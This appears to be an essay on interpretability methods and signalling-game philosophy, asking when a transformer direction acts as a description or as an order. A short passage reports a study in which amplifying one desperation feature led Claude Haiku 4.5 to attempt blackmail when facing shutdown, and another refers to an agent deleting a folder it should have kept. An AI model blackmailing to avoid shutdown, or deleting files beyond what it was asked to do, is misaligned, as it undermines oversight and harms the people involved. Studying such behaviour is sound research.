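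4. Let the later layers run on the mover head's new output, and measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" changes.

Step 3 works because the stream is a sum, so the experimenter can replace one term and leave the others unchanged. To test a single direction u, the experimenter changes only the amplitude along u, and the mover head's input becomes x + (u·Δ′ − u·Δ)u. The experimenter can also change only the head's query, key or value.

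Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model scores "Mary" 3 points above the alternative on the original prompt. Replacing the inhibition head's write for every reader reduces this lead to 1. Replacing it only for a mover in layer 9 leaves a lead of 1.8, and replacing it only for a mover in layer 10 leaves 2.6. Both movers read the signal, and the layer 9 mover depends on it more. The separate reductions of 1.2 and 0.4 add up to 1.6, less than the total reduction of 2. Other readers could account for the rest, or the two movers' effects could depend on each other.

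A component may use another's output even if freezing the other has little effect, because other components can compensate. In Wang's experiments, freezing the previous-token head with the strongest connection to every induction head in GPT-2 small removes only 1.9% of the copying ability. Freezing 24 other members of its community removes 13.5%, but freezing all 25 together removes 72.9%, although the induction heads are still intact.

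In path patching, compensation can take two forms. The reader may already get the same information from another writer, or later components may compensate for the change in the reader's output. Measuring the reader's own attention or activation, as well as the model's final answer, helps with compensation by later components but not with duplicate information from another writer.

A large effect can also be misleading. The patched input combines signals from two prompts, and in the example most of the stream is consistent with a repeated name while one term is not. Real text may never produce that combination, in which case the reader's response may be weak evidence of its normal role. Deleting a signal carries a similar risk. Later components are calibrated to a head's average output, so Wang froze heads at that average instead of setting them to zero. In GPT-Neo-125M, deleting two random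 dimensions of the stream destroyed 60–98% of the copying ability, so Wang left that model out of the experiment on shared directions.

The result also depends on the altered prompt. If the writer produces the same signal on both prompts, swapping the two writes has no effect, however many components read the signal.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Testing every channel between heads in GPT-2 small would take 28,512 runs per prompt, and testing the pairs of neurons would take hundreds of millions. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects of patching from gradients, which needs only a few passes through the model. Li and Subramani compared two such methods on six tasks and five models. The two methods selected sets of heads and MLP layers for the same task that had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. The sets that one of the methods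 selected for *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56. Because the methods disagree so much about which components matter, it would be unwise to rely on these estimates to list the components that read a signal.

### How many later features one feature affects

Heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to work with *features*, which a separately trained network extracts from a model's activations. Each feature ideally corresponds to something recognisable, such as the colour green. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, replaces a model's MLP layers with an approximation built from features. It then draws an *attribution graph* showing how the features affect one another and the output on a given prompt. A feature's *fan-out* is the number of later features it affects.

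A graph for one prompt shows only part of a feature's fan-out, since other prompts may activate other readers. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports a much broader count, though for a model of cell biology rather than language. The researchers traced 4,065 features in one layer through three later layers. The features had an average of 343 connections and a median of 284. Eight had none, 72 had more than 1,000, and the most for any feature was 2,138. An earlier analysis of 30 selected features had found an average of 1,737, but it covered twelve later layers and used more cells per feature.

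If language models are at all similar, a feature with a single reader would be rare. But many of these connections could be weak, and the number of readers depends heavily on how one counts them. Oskin found that about a dozen earlier components supply 90% of the net input to a typical neuron. The figure rises to many thousands if each contribution counts at its absolute size, so that positive and negative ones can't cancel. Since every connection has one writer and one reader, the lower figure implies that the average component is a main supplier to roughly ten neurons at a time, and the higher figure implies thousands.

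To predict what a feature does, it may be more useful to know which features read it than how many do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to green things and directly promote words related to green. One mainly affects later features for hexadecimal colour codes, and the other affects features for colour names. When the model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing the second feature changed its answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the first had no effect. When the model was asked for the hexadecimal value of green, suppressing the first feature changed its answer to the code for blue.

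The researchers then tested this on ten groups of similar-looking features, each with one member that changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group and scored each ranking from 0 (right feature first) to 1 (right feature last). Given examples of text that activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457 on average, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding a list of the later features that each one affected improved the score to 0.381, but adding the words that each feature directly promoted improved it only to 0.446.

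The researchers also looked at several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, which normally refuses to commit blackmail in a test where it is about to be shut down. Most of these features connected to later ones about discussing desperation, and only one connected to features about acting on it. Only that feature led the model to attempt blackmail when they amplified it.

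## How to tell an indicative signal from an imperative one

Only one of the desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5 led the model to attempt blackmail. All of them probably carry some information about the situation, and all of them affect later components, so this difference alone doesn't show that the one feature directs an act while the others describe a situation. We need a test that separates the two kinds of content. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly for animal calls and human language. They are easiest to compare when a signal has one sender and one receiver or, in a transformer, when a direction has one writer and one reader.

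### Who deliberates

Lewis distinguishes the two by which player has to deliberate. If the receiver has to deliberate to reach the best outcome and the sender doesn't, the signal is indicative. If the sender has to deliberate and the receiver only has to act, it is imperative. If both descriptions fit, it is neutral. A doctor who tells a patient to take a certain drug sends an imperative signal, because the doctor has made the choice that the patient doesn't know enough to make. Someone who mentions that the last train leaves at eleven sends an indicative one, because the listener still has to decide what to do.

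Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, extended this idea to animals and even cells by defining deliberation as any process that takes in information and eventually produces an output. One example is the California ground squirrel, which has one alarm call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground. The squirrels sometimes swap the calls, giving the "air" call when a ground predator is already close and the "ground" call when a bird of prey is still far away. Huttegger suggests that the "air" call is an imperative, which the others should obey at once, and that the "ground" call is an indicative, which leaves them time to work out a response.

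In Huttegger's game, both players choose whether to deliberate, in addition to choosing a signal or an act. The two states are equally likely. Both players get 1 if they do everything in the row for the actual state, and 0 otherwise:

| State | Sender | Receiver | Right act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (predator close) | Deliberates | Doesn't deliberate | Act 1 |
| 2 (predator far away) | Doesn't deliberate | Deliberates | Act 2 |

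Each player has 16 strategies, and 54 combinations of them are equilibria. In 16 of these the players never earn anything, and in 36 they succeed in only one of the two states. The other two are signalling systems in which the player who should deliberate does so in each state. They are the only equilibria in which a player who changes strategy alone always does worse. All of Huttegger's simulated populations ended up in one or the other. In both systems, the signal for state 1 is imperative and the signal for state 2 is indicative.

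In a second version of the game, players who choose the right act but swap roles still get ½. With this change, about a fifth of the simulated populations settled on having the same player always deliberate. If that player is the sender, every signal is imperative by Lewis's test, including the one for distant predators.

*On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (Franke, 2012) argues that a model of the difference between indicative and imperative signals should use the criteria linguists use to tell types of clause apart. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) restates Franke's point as an objection to testing for deliberation, since linguists working in the field don't identify an order by finding out whether anyone deliberated before speaking. Chen adds that the objection doesn't straightforwardly apply to animal signals. It seems no stronger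 against using the test on neural networks, which have no clauses to examine.

In Huttegger's game, deliberation is a disadvantage, which is a more serious problem for applying the game to networks. A squirrel that hesitates when a hawk is close may die. In a transformer, every component runs at every position and takes the same time whatever its input, so no reader gains by responding without further processing. The closest equivalent to time pressure is depth, since few layers remain to process the output of a reader near the end of the network.

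We would apply the test to a direction by comparing how much processing comes before the write with how much comes after the read. In the task with John and Mary, earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice, the inhibition heads pass this on, and a mover head shifts its attention. Most of the processing seems to come before the write, so the signal would be imperative. But this counts the earlier heads as part of the sender. An inhibition head does much less processing on its own, and Lewis's test does not specify where the sender begins.

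### What the signal is evidence of

The information test avoids this problem because it requires only probabilities. In *The flow of information in signaling games*, Skyrms defined the informational content of a signal in a way that generalises the philosophical notion of a proposition. The content is a list, or vector, with one entry for each state:

log₂ [ P(state given the signal) / P(state) ]

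Suppose there are four equally likely states and the sender uses a signal only in the second. The signal raises the probability of that state from ¼ to 1, which gives an entry of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The other probabilities fall to zero, so the whole vector is (−∞, 2, −∞, −∞). A signal that leaves every probability unchanged has a vector of zeros.

The same formula works for acts, with the probabilities of acts in place of those of states. If the receiver does act 2 when, and only when, it gets this signal, and does all four acts equally often overall, the vector for acts is also (−∞, 2, −∞, −∞). In a perfect signalling system, every signal singles out one state and one act, so its two vectors look the same and can't be used to tell whether it is indicative or imperative. Franke's *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning* describes the same result in Lewis's terms. Every message in a signalling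 system has both an indicative meaning, which is the set of states in which the sender uses it, and an imperative meaning, which is the set of acts it triggers.

The vectors can differ when signalling is less than perfect. According to Chen, Kevin Zollman proposed that a signal is imperative if it carries perfect information about the act but not about the state, and indicative if the reverse is true. Zollman's own game has two receivers, which makes a difference. Suppose that states 1 and 2 both call for act 1, that states 3 and 4 call for act 2, and that the sender uses one signal for each pair. The first signal has the vector (1, 1, −∞, −∞) for states and (1, −∞) for acts. It carries one bit about each, but it determines the act while leaving two states possible, so it is imperative by Zollman's criterion.

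Pain may be an imperative signal, since a burn, a cut and a sprain all call for protecting the injured part. In *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, Martínez and Klein (2016) modelled pain as a signalling game within a single organism and concluded that most of pain's content is imperative.

But the result depends on how we divide the states and acts. If we merge states 1 and 2 into one state, "danger", the first signal settles both the state and the act and is neutral again. If we divide act 1 into running left and running right, and the receiver does each half the time, the signal no longer settles the act. Language models, unlike games, don't come with a fixed list of states and acts.

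Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, also objects that payoffs play no role in these vectors. Skyrms calculates them only from the probabilities of the states and the two players' strategies. If a sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver always responds with the worst possible act, the signals still carry as much information as they would in a system that worked perfectly.

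Applying the test to a direction in the residual stream would require recording its amplitude over a large sample of text. Suppose that one eighth of the positions are in French and that the amplitude is high at exactly those positions. A high amplitude then carries 3 bits in favour of French. Suppose also that the neuron reading the direction fires at a quarter of all positions. If it always fires when the amplitude is high, the signal carries 2 bits in favour of firing and determines both the language and the response, so it is neutral. If the neuron fires at only half of the high-amplitude positions, because it also depends on other directions, the signal carries 1 bit in favour of firing and does not determine the response, so it is indicative by Zollman's criterion.

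These numbers would be only correlational, so the neuron might be firing because of another signal that also occurs in French text. Path patching could rule this out by changing the direction's amplitude for this neuron alone.

### Why the signal persists

Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that the same list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when it is a shopping list and in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan (1995) uses this example in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* to introduce a test based on what a signal is for. The *proper function* of a type of thing is whatever it has been doing that explains why it keeps being reproduced. It need not do this often. The blink reflex usually responds to harmless objects, but it persists because it occasionally keeps something out of the eye.

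On Millikan's account, a representation is directive if its function is to guide its users to bring about what it represents. It is descriptive if some condition has to hold for its users to succeed by relying on it in the usual way. A hen's food call is both. Its function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. This works only if there is food, so the call also describes food as being there.

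The call is therefore a pushmi-pullyu representation, which Millikan distinguishes from a description joined to an instruction. A user must combine a purely descriptive representation with a goal, or a purely directive one with facts, before it is of any use, and this requires a capacity for inference. The chicks don't need to infer anything, because the call leads directly to the act.

Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the teleosemantic account makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu, meaning that it has both descriptive and directive content. Teleosemantics is the family of theories, including Millikan's, that derive content from function. In the version Artiga discusses, every representation has a user whose function is to produce some effect. The representation's descriptive content comes from the state that explains the user's past success,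 and its directive content comes from the effect the representation is supposed to have on the user.

One reply is that only signals tied to particular responses have directive content, so a belief that can serve many purposes would be purely descriptive. Artiga answers that a theory of this kind can't determine what a belief describes without a definite set of effects that the belief is supposed to have, however broad. This seems right, but Millikan's distinction between the chicks and an animal that reasons still holds. A signal can lead to an act directly or only in combination with a separate goal, and we can check which happens even if both kinds of signal have some directive content.

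Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, turned the idea of function into something that can be calculated. Their definition applies when evolution or learning keeps the players at an equilibrium and the receiver responds differently to different signals. The functional content of a signal is again a vector with one entry per state:

1. Find the baseline, which is the average payoff if the receiver ignores all signals and always does whichever act is best overall.
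2. For each state in which the sender uses the signal, subtract the baseline from the payoff there. The entry is zero unless both players do better than their baselines. If their gains differ, take the smaller one.
3. Multiply each gain by the probability of the state given the signal, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

In one of their games there are three equally likely states but only two signals. The payoffs, which are the same for both players, are as follows:

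| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The players do best by using signal 1 for states 1 and 2, with act 1 as the response, and signal 2 for state 3, with act 3 as the response. Their average payoff is then 7. The baseline is 4, which they would get by always doing act 3. Signal 1 leads to a payoff of 7 in state 1, which is 3 above the baseline, and 4 in state 2, which equals the baseline. Its functional content is therefore (1, 0, 0), or "state 1", although it is equally likely to occur in state 2. If the payoff for act 1 in state 2 were 5, the baseline would still be 4, and the functional content would be (0.75, 0.25, 0), or "state 1 or state 2".

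This definition has the advantage of allowing for lies. In another game, males signal their quality to females, and low-quality males sometimes send the signal for high quality. The signal doesn't rule out either kind of male, so the information it carries isn't a definite claim that could be false. Its functional content is "high quality", because both players beat their baselines only when a female accepts a high-quality male. The signal is therefore false when a low-quality male sends it.

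In the game with three states, the definition also makes signal 1 false whenever the sender uses it in state 2, since the signal's content is "state 1". This is awkward because no better arrangement is possible with two signals.

The main problem with using functional content to tell indicative signals from imperative ones is that Shea and colleagues define it only for states. Extending the definition to acts wouldn't help, because signal 1 would then have one content about states and another about acts, as signals do in Lewis's basic game.

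In a trained model, the payoff is how well the model does on its training objective. Suppose a direction's amplitude is high in both French and Catalan text, and its reader makes French words more likely. If this improves predictions in French but worsens them in Catalan, the informational content is "French or Catalan" and the functional content is "French". An experimenter could estimate the signal's effect on the payoff by replacing it with its average value for that reader alone and measuring the change in prediction loss for each language. This wouldn't give the true baseline, because the reader's weights are adapted to having the signal. To find that baseline, the experimenter would have to retrain the reader without the signal.

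Millikan's distinction suggests a different experiment on the agent that deleted a folder it should have kept. If the direction records that the folder is a duplicate, it should lead to deletion only when the agent also represents an aim that deleting duplicates would serve, such as freeing disk space. The experimenter could remove that aim and keep the direction. If the component that reads the direction still triggers the deletion, the direction is working more like the hen's call than like a belief.

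### Whether the signal is enough

By Chen's test, a signal is imperative if it settles what the receiver should do and indicative if it does not. A passenger who says "turn left" is therefore giving the driver an imperative signal. "The shop is to the north" is indicative, because the driver should turn left if the car is facing east and right if it is facing west.

In Chen's game, the state of the world has three parts, a, b and c. Each has two possible values, which makes eight equally likely states. The sender sees a and b, and the receiver sees only c. The sender's message also has two parts, n and m, with two possible values each. Both players get 1 if the receiver does the act shown below and 0 if the receiver does the other:

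| What the sender sees | Right act if c₁ | Right act if c₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ and b₁ | Act 1 | Act 1 |
| a₁ and b₂ | Act 2 | Act 2 |
| a₂ and b₁ | Act 1 | Act 2 |
| a₂ and b₂ | Act 2 | Act 1 |

When a₁ holds, b alone determines the right act, but when a₂ holds, the receiver has to combine b with c, as the driver has to combine the shop's location with the car's direction.

Each row requires different behaviour from the receiver, so players who always succeed must use a different message for each row. Each of the 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four rows gives an equilibrium. In eight of these, one part of the message always matches a and the other always matches b. For instance, n₁ might go with a₁, n₂ with a₂, m₁ with b₁ and m₂ with b₂. Chen interprets n₁ as an imperative marker and n₂ as an indicative marker, similar to the grammatical difference between "Close the door" and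 "The door is closed". The messages n₁m₁ and n₂m₁ then have the same subject matter, b₁, but the first is imperative and the second is indicative.

In the other 16 equilibria, at least one part of the message has no consistent meaning of its own. In about a third of the runs where Chen's simulated players learned to succeed every time, they reached one of the eight equilibria with marking. Those eight are a third of the total, so the game doesn't appear to favour marking. In all 24 equilibria, some messages settle the act and others don't, because that difference comes from the payoffs.

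Chen considers the objection that n₁ means "a₁ holds", which would make every message in the game indicative. Chen accepts this interpretation as legitimate and claims only that reading n₁ as a marker is also plausible. The receiver's behaviour gives some further reason to doubt the marker reading. It has a separate response to each combination of n, m and c, and a receiver that learns only whole messages may have no use for a marker. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) points out that receivers in standard models don't interpret composite messages by their parts, and that when they lose the information from one part, they lose the information from the others as well. The paper also constructs receivers that do learn from the separate parts.

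The sufficiency test has to exclude translations into conditional orders. "The shop is to the north" can be translated as "turn left if you are facing east and right if you are facing west", which settles what the driver should do in each case. The test also makes every signal in Lewis's basic game imperative, because the receiver there has nothing else to consult. The lantern in the Boston church would count as an order simply because the model leaves out whatever else Paul Revere knew.

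This test is the easiest of the four to apply to a component. The experimenter holds the direction's amplitude fixed, varies the rest of the stream, and checks whether the reader's response changes. The induction head that reads the vector at "Potter" attends there only if the current word is "Harry", so its response changes and the signal is indicative for that head. The signal would be imperative if it matched some part of the query that was always present, because the head would then attend to that position whatever the current word was.

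Attention heads are well suited to the lower half of Chen's table. Suppose a writer puts +1 in the key for b₁ and −1 for b₂, and the head's query contains +1 for c₁ and −1 for c₂. The score is the product of the two, which is positive exactly when act 1 is right. A single neuron can't do this, because it adds its inputs, and no weighted sum of b and c gives the right answer in all four cases.

Whether a signal is indicative or imperative for a neuron can depend on its amplitude. Suppose a neuron's input rises by 0.5 for each unit of amplitude, and the rest of the stream contributes anything from −3 to 3. At an amplitude of 2, the direction adds 1, and whether the neuron fires depends on the other inputs, so the signal is indicative. At an amplitude of 8, it adds 4 and the neuron always fires, so the signal is imperative. Researchers often study a feature by amplifying it, as Anthropic's did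 with the desperation features. If they raise it above the amplitudes that occur in normal use, it may trigger by itself an act that ordinarily depends on other things too.

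## What changes when one signal has several receivers

With one sender and one receiver, each signal links the state it indicates to a single act. If there is a second receiver, the state may no longer correspond to a single act, because the same signal can trigger different acts in the two receivers.

Skyrms describes a simple game with two receivers, which he calls teamwork. The sender knows what needs to be done, but neither receiver can do all of it. Imagine a captain who can see the rocks around a ship, an engineer who can run the engine ahead or astern, and a helmsman who can steer left or right. Neither the engineer nor the helmsman can see outside. There are four equally likely states, and each requires its own pair of acts:

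| State | Engineer | Helmsman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ahead | Left |
| 2 | Ahead | Right |
| 3 | Astern | Left |
| 4 | Astern | Right |

All three players get 1 if both acts are right and 0 otherwise.

In Skyrms's version, the sender can address each receiver separately. Suppose the engineer and the helmsman each have a bell, which the captain can ring once or twice. The captain rings the engineer's bell once in states 1 and 2 and twice in states 3 and 4. The captain rings the helmsman's bell once in states 1 and 3 and twice in states 2 and 4. If the engineer goes ahead on one ring and astern on two, and the helmsman steers left on one ring and right on two, the ship is always safe. The meanings of one ring and two could be swapped on either bell or both, so four arrangements work perfectly. In each, a player who changes strategy alone always does worse, and Skyrms notes that evolving populations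 that come close to one of these arrangements will settle there.

Each bell carries half of the captain's information. One ring of the engineer's bell rules out states 3 and 4 and raises the probabilities of states 1 and 2 from ¼ to ½ each, which is 1 bit in favour of each. The engineer doesn't learn which of these two states holds and doesn't need to know.

Skyrms says we can think of the sender as either describing the situation or naming the best act, and that the two are equivalent in this game. They would differ if a state had more than one good pair of acts. Suppose the ship would also be safe going astern and right in state 1. If the engineer and the helmsman knew only that they were in state 1, the engineer might choose ahead and the helmsman right, and the ship would hit a rock. Orders would prevent this by telling each of them which act to choose.

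### One bell for everyone

Now suppose the ship has a single bell that both the engineer and the helmsman hear. If the captain can ring it only once or twice, the ship is safe at most half the time. Each signal leads to one pair of acts, and each pair is right in only one state, so two signals can produce the right acts in only two of the four states. For example, if the captain rang once in states 1 and 2 and twice in states 3 and 4, the engineer would always act correctly, but the helmsman would have to guess.

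The ship is always safe when there are four signals, from one ring for state 1 to four rings for state 4. Two rings identify state 2, so they carry 2 bits in favour of that state. But the engineer goes ahead on one ring or two, and the helmsman steers right on two rings or four, so each uses only 1 bit of the signal. The engineer acts as if two rings meant "state 1 or 2", the helmsman acts as if they meant "state 2 or 4", and only state 2 fits both.

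We could therefore say that two rings mean "state 2", or that they mean one thing to the engineer and another to the helmsman. The two interpretations give different results when the captain makes a mistake. Suppose the captain rings twice in state 1, so the ship goes ahead and right instead of ahead and left. If two rings mean "state 2", the signal was false. If they mean something different to each receiver, the signal was false for the helmsman but true for the engineer, to whom it meant "state 1 or 2", so an investigator who looked only at the engineer would find nothing wrong.

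The imperative interpretation has the same structure. Two rings could be one order, "ahead and right", with each receiver carrying out half of it, or two orders, "ahead" for the engineer and "right" for the helmsman.

Economists who study how a sender can best reveal information often treat signals as recommendations. *The Power of Signaling and its Intrinsic Connection* (2020) defines public signalling as the special case of private signalling in which every player gets the same signal, and notes that we can interpret private signals as recommended acts that the players are willing to carry out. On this view, one ring of the engineer's own bell means "ahead". A public signal would have to recommend an act for every player at once, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of players. If a ship had ten crew members with two possible acts each, and every combination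 were sometimes necessary, a captain with a private line to each person would need two signals per line, while a captain with one public bell would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, signals.

Neurons that read a single direction in the residual stream can produce only some combinations of acts, even though the direction's amplitude can take many values. Suppose that two neurons play the engineer and the helmsman, that each does act 1 (ahead or left) by firing and act 2 by staying silent, and that one shared direction is the only input that varies. Each neuron has a threshold and fires on one side of it. Two thresholds divide the possible amplitudes into at most three ranges, so the neurons can produce at most three of the four combinations. If the engineer's neuron fires above 0 and the helmsman's above 2, no amplitude makes only the helmsman's neuron fire, as state 3 requires, and the ship is lost in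 that state. With ten neurons, one direction can produce at most 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

The writer can avoid this limit by using two directions, one for each neuron, but each direction within the write would then have only one receiver. A group of neurons reading a single direction can also respond to a band of amplitudes in the middle of the range, which a single neuron can't do. For single neurons, a shared direction works best when their responses should rise and fall together or in opposition, as with the neurons that read one direction as a sign of French or English text.

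### Traffic lights and a single lamp

Lewis's basic game can't separate assertions from directives. In *Separating Directives and Assertions Using Simple Signaling Games* (2011), Kevin Zollman added a second receiver to separate them. In Chen's summary, the game has one sender, two receivers, two states, two signals and two acts. The receivers have to do different acts, and the state determines which receiver does which act.

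A bridge with a single lane works this way. Two drivers are waiting, one at the north end and one at the south end, and only one can cross at a time. In state 1 the north driver should go and the south driver should wait, and in state 2 it should be the other way round. (The payoff formula in Chen's summary rewards the same pair of acts in both states, which would make signals unnecessary. The equilibria that Chen goes on to describe work only if the pair is reversed in state 2, as it is here.)

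The sender can show both drivers the same colour, as a single lamp in the middle of the bridge would, with green for state 1 and red for state 2. The north driver then goes on green and the south driver goes on red. Zollman calls this an assertion equilibrium. The sender can instead show the drivers different colours, as ordinary traffic lights do. In state 1 the north driver sees green and the south driver sees red, in state 2 they see the reverse, and each driver goes on green. This is a directive equilibrium. Swapping green and red gives a second version of each equilibrium, and these four are the only arrangements in which the drivers always make the right choice.

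For Zollman, an indicative signal settles only the state and an imperative one only the act. To apply this criterion here, we have to average over the two drivers. Suppose the states are equally likely and we pick one of the drivers at random:

- With a single lamp, a driver who sees green is certainly in state 1. But only the north driver goes on green, so the probability that our driver goes is ½, the same as it was before we knew the colour. Green carries 1 bit about the state and none about the act.
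- With traffic lights, a driver who sees green certainly goes. But this driver is equally likely to be the north driver in state 1 or the south driver in state 2. Green carries 1 bit about the act and none about the state.

By Zollman's criterion, the lamp is indicative and the traffic lights are imperative. Chen points out that none of these equilibria contains both kinds of signal.

The directive equilibrium requires the sender to show the drivers different colours in the same state. The sender of a broadcast can't do this, which seems to leave only the assertion equilibrium, where every signal is indicative by Zollman's criterion. So if the components that read a direction are like the two drivers, the direction describes a state and doesn't direct an act.

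### Telling the receivers apart

That conclusion depends on the averaging. If we follow only the north driver, the two arrangements of the bridge look the same. Under both, this driver sees green in state 1 and red in state 2, and goes on green and waits on red. For this driver, green carries 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the act, as in Lewis's basic game, and is neutral by Zollman's criterion.

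The south driver does behave differently in the two arrangements. With the lamp, green goes with state 1 and waiting, and with traffic lights it goes with state 2 and going. But in both cases it singles out one state and one act, so it is neutral for the south driver too:

| | Bits about the state | Bits about the act |
|---|---|---|
| Single lamp, averaged over drivers | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic lights, averaged over drivers | 0 | 1 |
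| Either arrangement, north driver only | 1 | 1 |
| Either arrangement, south driver only | 1 | 1 |

We could also treat the two drivers as a team and count what they do together as one act. Green on the lamp then singles out state 1 and the joint act "north goes, south waits", as does the pair of colours with traffic lights. Both arrangements are again neutral.

The averages measure what someone could learn from a photograph of the light without knowing at which end of the bridge it was taken. That person could learn the state from a photograph of the lamp, but not what the nearest driver was about to do. With a traffic light, they could learn what the driver was about to do, but not the state. A transformer component's weights already determine how it responds, so unlike the person with the photograph, it needs no information about which reader it is.

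The averages also depend on how we describe the acts. Instead of "go" and "wait", we could say that each driver lets north or south traffic through. When the north driver goes and the south driver waits, both let north traffic through. Green on the lamp now carries 1 bit about the act as well as 1 bit about the state, so it is neutral. Green on a traffic light carries no information about the state or the act, because half the drivers who see it let north traffic through and half let south traffic through. The lights still direct the traffic perfectly, so the average doesn't capture anything that makes them useful.

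Whether a direction in a given network is indicative or neutral can also depend on how we describe the neurons' acts. Suppose neurons A and D read one direction with opposite signs, so A fires in French text and promotes French words, and D does the same for English. Suppose also that the two languages are equally common. If we describe the acts as firing and staying silent, the neurons are in Zollman's assertion equilibrium. The direction is then indicative, because a positive amplitude means the text is French but doesn't determine whether a neuron picked at random from the two fires. If we describe the acts as favouring French and favouring English, the direction is neutral, because a positive amplitude also means that both neurons favour French, A by firing and D by staying silent.

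It is hard to see how to calculate an average for the vector at "Potter". The induction head responds by attending to a position and the neuron by firing, and there is no criterion for whether these count as the same act or different acts.

### What remains of the difference

Traffic lights still seem more like orders than the lamp does, and we can explain this without averaging over two drivers. Real drivers may arrive at either end of the bridge. They can follow "go on green" at traffic lights without knowing which end they are at, but they need to know this to act on the lamp's colour. Under Chen's sufficiency test, which checks whether a signal settles the act without further information, the lights are therefore imperative and the lamp indicative for a single driver who uses both ends.

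A driver who always arrives from the north needs only the colour in both arrangements, so the difference between them disappears. That difference matters only when a receiver has to consult something else that varies, and a broadcast can have both receivers that do and receivers that don't.

An attention head's response to a signal can depend on more than the signal itself. The induction head compares the key at "Potter" with the query from every later position, so its response to the vector there also depends on where the query comes from. A neuron would have no such dependence if it always responded in the same way to a shared direction, whatever else was in the stream.

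The ship example shows that Zollman's criterion can also distinguish private from public signals without averaging. One ring of the engineer's own bell determines the act but leaves states 1 and 2 possible, so it is imperative. Two rings of the public bell determine both the act and the state, so they are neutral for the engineer.

Merging states 1 and 2 would make the private bell neutral too, as in games with one receiver. But the helmsman has to steer left in state 1 and right in state 2, so there is good reason to keep the states separate. A second receiver can therefore affect how finely we should divide the states, even when we are asking what a signal means to the first receiver.

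When we look at one receiver at a time, the public signal is neutral by Zollman's criterion on both the bridge and the ship, so the criterion gives no general reason to call a broadcast indicative. The lamp still offers some weaker support for the indicative interpretation, because "state 1" correctly translates green for both drivers, while neither "go" nor "wait" does. To translate green as one order for both, we need a list such as "north goes, south waits".

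This advantage disappears when the receivers should all do the same thing. If both drivers had to stop in state 1 and go in state 2, "stop" would be as good a translation for both as "state 1". The advantage is also less clear in the ship example, where "state 2" fits how the captain uses two rings but is more specific than anything the engineer or the helmsman responds to.

### Two audiences with different interests

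So far, all the players have gained from the same outcomes. When their interests differ, making a signal public can also change whether the receivers have reason to rely on it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, 1989) analyses this with a model that has two states and two receivers, who each choose between two acts. *Cheap talk* is communication that doesn't reduce the sender's payoff and that nobody can check.

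Suppose a firm knows whether demand for its product is high or low. Investors want to put money into the firm only if demand is high, and a competitor wants to enter the market only if demand is high. The firm always wants the investment and never wants the competitor, but how much it gains depends on demand. In this invented example, the gains are as follows:

| Demand | Firm's gain if investors invest | Firm's gain if the competitor stays out |
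|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 1 |
| Low | 1 | 3 |

If the firm talks to each audience privately, it will always tell the investors that demand is high and the competitor that demand is low. Neither audience has reason to believe the firm, so the messages carry no information.

A public statement can be honest. Suppose both audiences believe the firm. If demand is high, the firm gains 3 by telling the truth, which brings in the investment, and only 1 by lying, which keeps the competitor out. If demand is low, it gains 3 by telling the truth, which keeps the competitor out, and 1 by lying. The firm does best by telling the truth in both cases, so both audiences can rely on what it says.

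Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, call this *mutual discipline*, because the presence of each receiver makes the sender's message to the other credible. In their model, the state θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender wants both receivers to choose acts as close to θ as possible, while receiver i wants to choose θ + b_i, where b_i is that receiver's bias. Each receiver's loss is the squared distance between its act and the act it wants, and the sender's loss is the sum of the squared distances between the two acts and θ.

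Suppose both receivers believe whatever the sender says, and the sender reports θ + Δ. The receivers then choose θ + Δ + b₁ and θ + Δ + b₂, so the sender loses

(Δ + b₁)² + (Δ + b₂)²

This is smallest when Δ = −(b₁ + b₂)/2. How far the sender wants to distort a public message therefore depends on the average of the two biases. If the messages were private, the sender would want to distort each one by its receiver's full bias.

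If the two biases are −½ and ½, they cancel, and the sender loses ½ + 2Δ². This loss is smallest when the sender tells the truth (Δ = 0), so a public message can reveal the state exactly. A private message to either receiver would carry no information, because a bias of ½ is too large for any honest communication.

A second receiver can also make communication worse. If the biases are 0 and ½, the sender can be completely honest with the unbiased receiver in private. In public, the average bias of ¼ is just large enough to rule out any informative message, so the unbiased receiver learns nothing either.

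Between these cases, a public message can be honest but vague. With biases of 0 and 0.3, the sender can reliably say whether θ is above or below 0.8. When the message is "below", the receivers expect a state of 0.4 on average and choose 0.4 and 0.7. When it is "above", they expect 0.9 and choose 0.9 and 1.2. If θ is 0.8, the sender loses 0.17 with either message. At any other value, the true message leads to a smaller loss than the false one. In private, the unbiased receiver would have learned θ exactly and the biased one would have learned nothing.

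The biased receiver therefore learns more from a public message than from a private one, and the unbiased receiver learns less. Goltsman and Pavlov found that a sender can often convey more by combining public and private messages than by using either kind alone.

Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in an earlier version of the paper, also proved that the receivers' responses to a public message always differ by b₂ − b₁. Both receivers hear the same message and so form the same beliefs about the state. They act differently only because their aims differ. With biases of −½ and ½, a public report that θ is 0.6 leads them to choose 0.1 and 1.1. The message therefore seems to have the same indicative content for both.

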